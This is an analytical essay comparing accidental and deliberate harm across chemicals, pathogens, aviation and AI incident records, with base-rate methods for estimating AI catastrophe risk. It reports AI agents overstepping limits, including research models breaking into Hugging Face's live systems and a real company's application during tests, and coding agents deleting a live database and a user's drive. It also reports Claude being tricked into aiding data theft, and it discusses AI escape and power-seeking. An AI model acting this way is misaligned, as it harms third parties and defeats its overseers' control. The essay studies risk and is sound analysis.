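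Defences against one kind of attack can make another easier. After hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain, then flew the plane into a mountain. Many airlines responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, which helps only if the second person can stop the first. Digital Journal's *How airlines try to make sure pilots are safe to fly* (2026) reports that, according to Israeli officials, a flydubai co-pilot attacked the captain during a recent flight to Tel Aviv.

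### Chemicals and the dispute over Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction heated the tank until tonnes of toxic gas escaped over the city. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000. It is generally considered the worst industrial accident in history, though the company that controlled the plant denies it was an accident.

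Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant, says a disgruntled worker deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. Consultants working for the company argued this in 1988, citing a missing pressure gauge, a witness who described a hose near the tank, and the position of valves that should have blocked water from elsewhere. Critics think water leaked into the tank through pipes that workers were washing without the metal disc that should have sealed the tank off. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the equipment for neutralising or burning escaped gas was not ready for use. In 2010 an Indian court convicted the subsidiary and seven of its former managers of causing death by negligence.

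The company's allegation of sabotage is weak evidence by itself, with a Bayes factor near 1, because a firm facing huge compensation claims has reason to allege sabotage whether or not it happened. The question has to be settled by the physical evidence, which the two sides interpret differently. Those responsible for a disaster also often control much of the evidence about it. In the similar case of Sverdlovsk, officials gave a false cause because the true one would have exposed an illegal weapons programme.

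Even if the company is right, the disaster is hard to classify. By its account, the worker wanted to ruin a batch of chemicals and did not foresee thousands of deaths. The disaster would then count as deliberate harm only if that category includes unintended results of intentional damage, and otherwise as an accident. Working safety equipment might have limited the deaths in either case.

The Bhopal accident killed many times more people in one night than terrorists killed with chemicals in half a century. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 incidents with 44 deaths in total. It counts seven deaths in Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, while other sources count at least 13, but the difference is too small to change the comparison.

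States have killed even more people. Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Grunden and Tuovinen report that Japan used chemical weapons in China on more than 2,000 occasions. They also report that Iraq used them against Iran and, in 1988, against its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja, where up to 5,000 people died. Nazi Germany murdered well over a million people with gas in its extermination camps.

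### War and the records side by side

Deliberate harm exceeds accidental harm most clearly in war and mass killing. The essay on ideological fanaticism lists 116 episodes since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and there is no similarly long list of accidents on that scale. The Second World War alone killed about 70 million people or more. But road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, more than war does in most years, though only a few at a time.

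The table covers different periods for different fields, so it is safer to compare causes within a field than to compare fields with each other.

| Field and cause | Events | Deaths | Worst event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens, accident (1975–2016) | About 65 | About 80–115, or up to 700,000 with the 1977 influenza | 1977 influenza, or else Sverdlovsk (68–105) |
| Pathogens, deliberate (1975–2016) | 6, some only alleged | At least 87 | Rhodesia, 1978–79 (at least 82) |
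| Pathogens, Japan's wartime use | One long campaign | Tens to hundreds of thousands of deaths and casualties | The same |
| Nuclear weapons, accident (US, 1950–80) | 32 | None from a nuclear explosion | None |
| Nuclear weapons, deliberate | 2 | 110,000–210,000 | Hiroshima (70,000–140,000) |
| Airliners, accident and other causes (about 2012–22) | Dozens | 1,745 | Lion Air, 2018 (189) |
| Airliners, crashed by a pilot (2013–22) | 4, of which 2 officially confirmed by 2022 | 554 | Malaysia 370 (239), if deliberate |
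| Chemicals, industrial accident | No complete count | At least 3,787 at Bhopal alone | Bhopal, if an accident |
| Chemicals, terrorism (1970–2021) | 353 | 44 | Tokyo subway, 1995 (7 to 14) |
| Chemicals, used by states | Over 2,000 by Japan alone | Over a million | Nazi extermination camps |
| War and mass killing since 1800 | 116 episodes above 100,000 deaths | Over 100 million | Second World War (70 million or more) |

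In the first column, accidents lead for pathogens, nuclear weapons and airliners. In the second, the harm from nuclear weapons is entirely deliberate, accidents still lead for airliners, and the result for pathogens depends on how one treats the 1977 influenza and whether one includes the 1930s and 1940s. In the last column, intent leads for nuclear weapons and chemicals, and possibly for airliners. A writer could therefore honestly report either accidents or malice as the main danger in these technologies, depending on the column used.

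In the deliberate cases, terrorists and lone attackers killed few people with pathogens and chemicals, and none with nuclear weapons. Governments caused nearly all the large death tolls. The main exception is the attacks of September 2001, in which the hijackers needed no weapons programme because they used existing airliners. Treating "misuse" as a single category hides the difference between many weak attackers and a few powerful ones.

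### What forecasters made of the biological record

In its 2022 tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to turn such records into probabilities. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of a small group of biorisk specialists. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

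| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected laboratory escapes killing 1,000 or more by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Expected bioweapon attacks killing 1,000 or more by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |

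Only the last two rows separate accident from intent, because the engineered pathogens in the first four could escape from a laboratory or come from an attacker. Superforecasters expected about three times as many deadly attacks as deadly escapes, and the experts expected nearly seven times as many. The order is reversed in Manheim and Lewis's list, where accidents are much more common, but most of those accidents killed nobody, while the forecasts used a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

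Very few historical cases reach that level. Williams counts one state attack in the twentieth century, Japan's, and none by terrorists. Most teams therefore started from a base rate of zero for most bioweapon questions, then raised it because they expected technology to make pathogens easier to build. Some forecasters argued against a large increase because bioweapons are hard to aim and states have more convenient ways to kill people.

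Teams had more past events to count for natural pathogens. They most often put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a probability of 20–24% by 2100. The superforecasters' median forecast was much lower, at 3.63%, mainly because of modern medicine. They started from the base rate, but their forecast depended more on their judgement of how much the world has changed.

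The experts' median forecast was zero attacks killing 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave an engineered pathogen a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The dates differ, but Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on catastrophe and extinction, and the tournament had recruited some of its experts because of their interest in existential risk. The forecasts also date from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

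### What could carry over to AI

Frequent accidents seem likely with AI too, because their causes are ordinary. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69% of which involved procedural errors. The scientist in Taiwan who hurried to catch a flight faced much the same pressure as a developer who skips tests to meet a release date.

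The ratio of accidents to attacks is less likely to transfer to AI. Biological attacks are rare partly because they are difficult, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts showed. Misusing a language model for fraud takes far less skill and equipment, and people were already doing it by 2023. In this respect AI is closer to computer security, where attacks happen every day, than to biology. A forecaster could reasonably expect many AI accidents without applying the ten-to-one ratio from the laboratory records.

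Hiroshima, the extermination camps and the history of war support the idea that the worst cases are deliberate. But the people responsible have usually needed a large organisation. Japan's main biological weapons centre, for example, employed about 3,000 people. If AI replaces much of that staff, smaller groups may be able to cause harm that only states could cause before, which would strengthen the analogy.

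However, most of the accidents in these records involved things that could not spread by themselves. The gas at Bhopal dispersed, and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk did not pass from person to person. The influenza virus did spread between people, and the 1977 epidemic may have killed more people than the atomic bombs, though nobody intended harm. A misaligned AI system that copied itself or sought power would be more like the virus than the gas. Whether intent would also cause the worst AI disasters depends on whether an AI accident can grow after the first mistake. If it can, the records of hazards that don't spread understate the harm accidents could do.

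The aviation record supports a third expectation, that deliberate harm will make up a larger share of the risk as safety work prevents accidents. If developers learn to build AI systems that reliably follow instructions, the remaining danger will come increasingly from people who give harmful instructions. But the shift in aviation took half a century and hundreds of fatal crashes, which investigators could study one at a time. AI developers may learn from small failures in the same way. However, small failures may not resemble one that disempowers humanity, and developers can't learn from repeated failures of that kind.

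Defences against deliberate harm can also make accidents more likely. After the anthrax letters, the United States greatly expanded research on pathogens that terrorists might use. Manheim and Lewis think this plausibly led to more laboratory accidents, both because there was more work and because laboratories may have followed safety rules less closely in the rush. They add that training more people to grow dangerous pathogens could create more potential attackers than it stops. AI researchers who build dangerous systems to study defences face a similar trade-off, because those systems could escape or be stolen. However, some defences against AI misuse, such as checking customers' identities, do not require building anything dangerous.

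The 24% share for pilots comes from an industry that had already eliminated most of its accidents. AI developers have not yet done this. Applying a mature industry's share to AI would therefore probably overstate how much of the early risk comes from deliberate harm, unless AI is unusually easy to misuse.

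## What records of AI incidents show

Forecasters can use records of harm from AI itself as well as ratios from laboratories and airlines. Several groups collect cases in which AI hurt someone or nearly did, and researchers have sorted many of these cases by whether the harm was intentional. But nearly all the harms are small, and most entries come from news reports, so the counts depend on what journalists and editors notice.

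### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near misses from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors also search the news. The editors merge all articles about one event into a single numbered incident. Incident numbers had passed 1,800 by mid-November 2026. The editors' guide, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated", so AI need not be the main cause and the allegation need not be proven.

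The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the news automatically. It also counts hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. When the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. The two projects define an incident only slightly differently, so most of this sixfold gap probably comes from how each one searches. By November 2026 the OECD's monitor held about 19,000 incidents and hazards combined.

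### How a language model judges intent

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the cases in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the two steps. First the model summarises the reports on an incident and assigns labels from the MIT causal taxonomy, including whether the harm was intentional. Then it rates the severity of the harm in each of several categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. For the ratings, the model is given only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led it to give wrong ratings.

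The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot test of the method. Two reviewers classified ten incidents independently and then resolved their disagreements, and eight language models classified the same incidents. On the causal labels, every model matched the reviewers' final answers more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other. Severity was harder to judge, and the two reviewers' agreement on it was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few to give a precise error rate for either kind of label.

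One published set of these classifications, on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, covers 988 incidents. The model labelled 560 of them unintentional (57%), 416 intentional (42%) and 12 unclear or mixed.

The classifier's estimate of the share of misuse is 29% or 42%, depending on which label is used. The 42% counts all intentional incidents, but the model labelled a human as the main cause in only 281 cases, so it must have attributed well over 100 of the intentional incidents mainly to an AI system. A separate label for the type of risk puts 283 incidents, or 29%, under malicious actors and misuse.

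For an older set of 100 incidents that analysts classified by hand, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 accidents, 4 deliberate or expected harms and 24 unclear cases. These analysts judged whether the system had behaved as the people responsible for it expected, while the MIT taxonomy classifies harms by whether they were an expected result of pursuing a goal. This difference partly explains the jump from 4% to 42%.

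### The rise in intentional harm

The trend within the MIT tracker is more informative, because the same classifier labelled the incidents from every year. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share attributed to weak capability or robustness, meaning unreliable performance, fell over the same period.

The MIT AI Risk Repository now classes about half of the incidents in its full dataset as intentional, compared with 42% (416 of 988) in an earlier, smaller set. If the full dataset holds 1,460 incidents, about 730 are intentional, which means that about 314 of the 472 later additions are, or 67%. This estimate is rough, because it would be 57% if "about half" meant 47%, and 76% if it meant 53%. It also assumes that nobody relabelled the first 988 incidents.

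Tools that generate convincing video, voices and images account for much of the rise. Before 2023, the most common incidents involved self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that deepfake videos, which falsely show real people, have since produced more incidents than those three combined. It also reports that incidents involving malicious actors have grown eightfold since 2022.

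The falling share of incidents involving unreliable systems doesn't mean that AI fails less often, because the number of these incidents could also have grown, just more slowly than the number of scams. Extending these trends gives a forecast of what the database will record, which also depends on whether its editors change what they look for.

### Deepfakes and agents in the cases from 2025 and 2026

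According to the news site TechRound, Cybernews analysed the 346 incidents that the database logged in 2025 and found deepfakes (fake audio, video or images) in 179 of them (52%) and fraud in 132. Since 107 involved both, 204 (59%) involved at least one of the two. Many were small crimes against individuals. For instance, a woman in Florida lost $15,000 after hearing an imitation of her daughter's voice.

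Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, groups new entries by theme every three months. The table combines the February to April figures from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) with the May to July figures from the next roundup. Entries are dated by when editors added them, and some of the events happened years earlier.

| Type of incident | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
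| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| False citations and other errors in formal documents | 10 | 19 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies | 7 | 8 |
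| Other | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Most incidents in the top three rows involved someone who meant to deceive or hurt people. These rows make up 45% of the entries in the first period and 43% in the second. Errors in documents and failures of vehicles, robots and devices are mostly accidents, and their combined share rose from 16% to 25%.

AI agents, which can act on files, accounts and computer networks, appear in both accidents and misuse. Among the accidents in the February to April roundup, one coding agent deleted a company's live database while working on a test version, and another erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache. The roundup also lists people who tricked Anthropic's Claude into helping them steal Mexican government data. Atherton separates such cases by whether delegated work went wrong or someone used the system for abuse.

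Some of the most serious agent incidents happened during safety and security tests. The AI Incident Database records that OpenAI models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In another entry, an Anthropic research model failed to reach a test's fictional target, scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into a real company's application. According to the entry, the model stopped after recognising that the target was real. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access that the company had not intended.

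Both break-ins could count as intentional under the MIT taxonomy because the models were pursuing a goal, but the break-ins were accidents if neither company wanted an attack on a real target.

### When only severe harm counts

Fraud dominates the counts but rarely kills anyone, so the split by intent could change if we counted only severe incidents. Eight of the 100 incidents in the older set were fatal. Analysts judged only four of the 100 deliberate or expected, so at least half of the fatal incidents were accidents or unclear. For 2025, Cybernews considered the 37 cases of violent or unsafe content the most severe. In some of these, chatbots gave dangerous advice about self-harm, which their developers presumably did not want.

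The deaths in the May to July roundup had different causes. They include a woman's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT and a fatal crash that happened, according to the driver, while a driver-assistance system was on. Others died in a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped the attacker plan. If ChatGPT did help, the shooting was a case of misuse, though the attacker may not have needed the help.

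Other fatal cases are difficult to classify. One entry concerns a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. The operators meant to use lethal force, but if they didn't know the target was a school, they didn't intend those deaths. Another entry concerns Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. If better warnings would have saved even 1% of them, the failure led to about 500 deaths, far more than in a typical entry in the database.

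The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which measures severity differently, counted 10 incidents with a high impact on national security in 2023 and 29 in 2024. It attributes the large majority of incidents to systems under human control, and fewer each year to fully autonomous ones. Harm caused under human control may still be unintended, since a person can operate a system badly.

Accidents therefore probably cause a larger share of fatal incidents than of all incidents, but the fatal cases are too few, and their causes too disputed, to give a reliable percentage. At the level of national security, the evidence may point more to misuse than to accidents.

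### What distorts the counts

Press coverage favours striking explanations. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, faults interrupted Microsoft's email and office services, grounded flights across the United States for over four hours, delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and took down some Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The title of Mathis's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026) presupposed that AI played a role. But *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that there had been a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, which it traced to a hidden defect in a network fix.

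AI had an indirect role in the NSA's case. In October, AI tools had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The US director of national intelligence said that some systems did not restart properly after engineers patched these flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA. Whether this counts as an AI incident depends on how loosely one reads "implicated". If it does, it was an accident that people caused while trying to prevent misuse.

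Because reporting is mostly voluntary, the record also depends on who searches for incidents. After reading about fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. That search added 14 of the 25 political entries in the May to July roundup, from a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

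A search for cyberattacks has a similar effect. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has very few of them among its malicious incidents. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which covers only cyberattacks, lists 289 since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have used it: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. The list includes only misuse, so adding it to a general database would raise the share of intentional harm even though nothing in the world had changed.

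AI companies see failures that the public does not. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and other developers had recorded at least tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. By contrast, the public AI Incident Database added 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity between May and July. If the database held 1,800 incidents, half of them intentional, adding 10,000 unintended agent failures disclosed by companies would lower the intentional share from 50% to about 8%. Companies also see attempts at misuse that never reach the news, and disclosing those would raise the share again. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to report only the most serious incidents.

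Projects that search for such failures find far more than general databases do. An observatory for loss of control over AI, run by the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The July figure is twice the number of incidents of all kinds that the AI Incident Database added in three months.

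No database counts how often people use AI without harm, so none can give a failure rate. Cybernews found ChatGPT named in 35 of the 2025 cases, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. If ChatGPT had ten times as many users as one of the others, its rate per user would be about a third as high. Without usage counts, comparisons over time are also unclear. A rise in scams could mean that a larger share of users misuse AI, or that AI has many more users and the same small share misuse it.

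The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the number of victims. One entry covers a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, while another covers a woman in Ontario who lost $14,000. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes counting harm that is spread across many people, or across many uses of one model, as an unsolved problem. Counting victims instead of incidents would give far more weight to large fraud operations and to faults in widely used products.

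### From small harms to catastrophes

The record is good evidence that small harms from AI, both intentional and unintentional, are common. Criminals in many countries use AI for fraud, and ordinary failures keep happening. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. But lower bounds don't show the ratio of intentional to unintentional incidents. If the lower bound were 900 for each, the true numbers could be 1,000 intentional and 50,000 unintentional, or the other way round.

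Very few incidents fall in the categories closest to a catastrophe. Of the 283 incidents of malicious use in the set of 988, 193 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, 84 were disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns, and only 6 were cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Of the 261 system failures, 253 came from weak capability or robustness. The other 8 cover everything else, including AI systems that pursue their own goals. A forecaster comparing misuse with misalignment would have at most 14 cases, and none of them was a catastrophe.

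The motives behind small harms also differ from the motives for mass killing. A fraudster wants money, so he needs living victims who have some. An increase in fraud is evidence that people will misuse AI when it is easy and profitable, but it is almost no evidence about how many would try to kill millions. We could see about half of small incidents being intentional whether most catastrophes would come from accidents or from misuse, so that figure barely helps us tell which is more likely (its Bayes factor is close to 1).

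Small incidents are more informative when a larger version could be catastrophic. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* follows aviation, where an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. One example is a small fire that the crew quickly puts out, since a larger one could destroy the aircraft. Comparable warnings for AI are an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a real company, for loss of control, and a cyberattack in which AI does much of the work itself, for misuse. *AI Hacking Incidents* found AI doing attack work in none of its 27 cases from 2024, 13 of 80 from 2025 and 79 of 177 from 2026. A fake celebrity advertisement is less informative because it is not a smaller version of either catastrophe.

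To estimate risk from such warnings, a forecaster would need to know how often agents had the chance to do something similar and what stopped them. Anthropic's model reportedly stopped because it identified its target as real, which is reassuring about that model but offers no protection from a system that would continue anyway. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. Without these, outsiders often cannot tell whether an agent misunderstood its task, followed a malicious instruction or knowingly ignored a limit.

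## Reference classes for a catastrophe that has never happened

A base rate for an AI catastrophe at the higher thresholds has to come from other kinds of event. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) used this approach to estimate the chance that AGI more capable than people would cause human extinction by 2070, and the share of humanity's resources it would come to control. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to do this.

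### Six substitutes for a missing record

The first class consists of newly intelligent species. About half of megafauna species, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans reached them. Among genera, which are groups of related species, the share was 67%. Humans may be a special case, since Freitas-Groff found no other ape that had wiped out many species. He therefore also divides the figure for species by 8, the number of living great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and by about 450, the number of primate species, which gives 0.1%. The class also covers mammals that people brought to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

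Freitas-Groff counted past inventions that people might once have feared would end humanity, none of which did. The study uses US recalls of cars, drugs and meat for product defects, and extrapolates from recorded incidents with existing AI systems to one that kills 8 billion people. The known extinction threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. The last class is governments and corporations, included on the theory that organised groups are already more intelligent than individuals. It supplies only a figure for control of resources.

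The table gives Freitas-Groff's weighted averages for a period of fifty years.

| Class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Control of resources, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 5.99% |
| Past inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 13.67% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% | – |
| Existing AI systems | 0.0718% | 0.139% | 30.5% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | – |
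| Governments and corporations | – | – | 20% |

The study's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets these classes. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, then to known extinction threats, and calls the work rough. Some of the figures contradict each other. The body of the document has 8.24% where the summary has 6.69%, and the geometric mean for existing AI systems is higher than that class's largest estimate (0.104%), which is impossible for an average.

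The estimates for control of resources are much higher, from 5% to 60%. Humans use about half of the world's land, for example, and US government spending equals about 44% of the country's GDP. But these percentages measure influence rather than harm. In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff explained that people might still decide what AI systems do with the resources. If AI ran half the economy exactly as people wished, the figure would be 50% without any catastrophe.

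### Two averages of the same estimates

The arithmetic mean for product defects, 2.29%, is about 35 times the geometric mean, 0.0645%. A few high estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, while very low estimates greatly reduce a geometric mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and their geometric mean is 0.1%.

The estimates for defects are much further apart, ranging from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years of production, to about 1 in 5 billion, the chance of dying from recalled meat. To get the second figure, Freitas-Groff multiplied the share of meat that producers recall, 0.021%, by an assumed one-in-a-million risk of death from recalled meat. US regulators have used one in a million as a benchmark for cancer risk.

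These estimates don't share a definition of "a defect". The recall of a car model and the death of a customer are different events, so neither average measures how often defects happen. If the estimates were rival guesses at one unknown probability, a forecaster making a bet should use the arithmetic mean, as with the two-step example in the discussion of Bates's simulations. The lack of a shared definition also affects the overall result, where the arithmetic mean across all the extinction classes is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%, more than 100 times lower.

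### Why the classes are not failure paths

The rates for product defects (2.29%) and known extinction threats (0.00539%), which include bioterrorism, can't be used to compare the likelihood of misdesign and misuse. The first figure is for serious defects and the second is for extinctions, so the roughly 425-fold difference between them is meaningless.

Changing what counts as harm reverses the ranking. Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that a defective component kills a car owner at about 1 in 27 million, which makes the known extinction threats look about 1,500 times as likely as deadly defects. The ranking also reverses if one counts bioterrorist attacks as loosely as defects. About one attack happens each year, and most are harmless, so at least one attack over fifty years is almost certain, while the figure for defects is still 2.29%.

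The classes also don't separate accident from intent. Asteroids and exploding stars are neither misuse nor accidents with a technology. The species class describes what can happen when a much more capable agent arrives, which could be a misaligned AI system or an obedient one that serves a dictator. Freitas-Groff's averages therefore estimate the absolute probability of extinction from AI by any path, and dividing one by another doesn't give a path's conditional share.

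A fair comparison of accidents and misuse needs the same activity, period and threshold for both, as in the records for laboratories and airliners. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites such a comparison for a much larger harm, a global pandemic. Gryphon Scientific assessed research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic and estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in the United States would start a global one. It judged the risk from deliberate misuse of the same research to be about as serious. These risks are modelled because no pandemic is known for certain to have started in either way.

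### What zero catastrophes imply

The average of 3.94% for past inventions comes from a class in which extinction has never happened. The observed frequency of extinction is zero, but few people would conclude from a dozen harmless inventions that the next one cannot be dangerous. Statisticians avoid that conclusion by starting with a prior over the possible risks and updating it on the absence of extinctions so far.

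Laplace's rule starts by treating every risk per trial between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Here a trial is one threatening invention. If the true risk is p, the chance of n quiet trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The estimate is the average of all possible values of p, each weighted by that chance:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Freitas-Groff instead used the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on risks near 0 and near 100%. The same calculation then gives 0.5/(n + 1). After twelve quiet trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/14, or 7.1%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/13, or 3.8%.

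Both formulas in effect add imaginary trials to the record. Laplace's rule adds two trials and one catastrophe, and the Jeffreys prior adds one trial and half a catastrophe. Because the real record contains no catastrophes, the numerator of each estimate comes entirely from the prior. The last column below uses a third prior, which adds one trial and a hundredth of a catastrophe.

| Quiet trials | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | Prior starting at 1% |
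|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | 11.1% | 6.3% | 0.13% |
| 12 | 7.1% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

More quiet trials lower every estimate but don't close the proportional gaps between them. Even after 1,000 trials, Laplace's rule gives twice the Jeffreys figure and 100 times the figure in the last column. The estimate also depends on how firmly the forecaster holds the prior. A forecaster who held a 1% prior as firmly as if it came from one catastrophe in 100 earlier trials would lower it only to 1/112, or 0.9%, after twelve quiet trials.

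One can avoid choosing a prior by asking instead which risks the record makes implausible. If each invention carried a 32% risk, twelve in a row would be harmless 1% of the time. Twelve harmless inventions are therefore good evidence against a risk much above 32%, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 0.01%.

The number of trials is also a matter of judgement. Freitas-Groff's results imply that the study used counts of about 7, 9 and 81, depending on which inventions seemed threatening and whether several versions of one technology counted separately. The Jeffreys estimates for those counts range from 6.3% down to 0.6%. Counting each of humanity's roughly 200,000 years, instead of each invention, as a trial without a catastrophe gives a risk of 1 in 400,000 a year, or about 0.0125% over fifty years. That is about 300 times lower than the 3.8% from twelve inventions,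 though both calculations rest on humanity's survival so far.

Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimate from inventions as an upper bound, because it starts from 50% and ignores humanity's long survival. But that survival is mostly evidence about natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and the record would be the same whether or not a new technology were dangerous.

### Survivorship

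A record of zero extinctions also needs careful interpretation because nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out. Everyone who consults the record will find no extinctions in it, however dangerous the past was. This observation selection effect is often called survivorship bias.

Suppose humanity was equally likely to have arisen on a safe planet, where intelligent life has a 99% chance of lasting as long as we have, or on a dangerous one, where the chance is 10%. The argument for correcting the record is that observers on either planet are certain to find themselves alive. On this view, our survival is not evidence about which planet we are on (its Bayes factor is 1), so the probability that ours is dangerous stays at 50%.

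The counterargument is that a dangerous planet is much less likely to have any observers by now. Survival is 9.9 times as likely on the safe planet, so the odds of danger fall from 1:1 to 1:9.9, a probability of about 9%. A common comparison is with a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but could still reasonably suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose.

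The two arguments differ on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence about the world, and philosophers have not settled this. The firing squad example supports the second argument, but the parallel is imperfect because the prisoner existed before the shots. In the planet example, the choice between the arguments changes the probability of danger by a factor of more than five, so it matters how much of the evidence about AI that choice affects.

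Freitas-Groff thinks the effect applies mainly to natural risks, and that biological weapons, nuclear weapons and other modern threats are too recent for it to matter much. This is right if those risks have been small. At a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, humanity would survive eighty years of nuclear weapons in 92% of possible histories, and no one would be left to observe the other 8%. At a 5% annual risk, humanity would survive in fewer than 2%, so nearly all the disasters would go unobserved. The claim that the effect barely matters for recent risks therefore assumes that those risks have been small, which is part of what the record was supposed to show.

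Selection can also push an estimate up. We can observe that mammoths went extinct because we belong to the species that outlived them, and people choose humans as the model for AI because humans had such a drastic effect. Dividing by 8 or 450 is meant to correct for this. The correction is debatable, since the most intelligent species may be the best model for a system more intelligent than any species.

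### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

People do survive and record smaller disasters, so another method is to measure how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, and to extend that pattern to sizes nobody has seen. Researchers most often use a power law. In its simplest form, the share of events that kill at least x people is x^(−k), where k is a constant. If k is 0.5, events that kill at least ten times as many people are about three times as rare (10^0.5), whether the step is from 10 deaths to 100 or from 10 million to 100 million.

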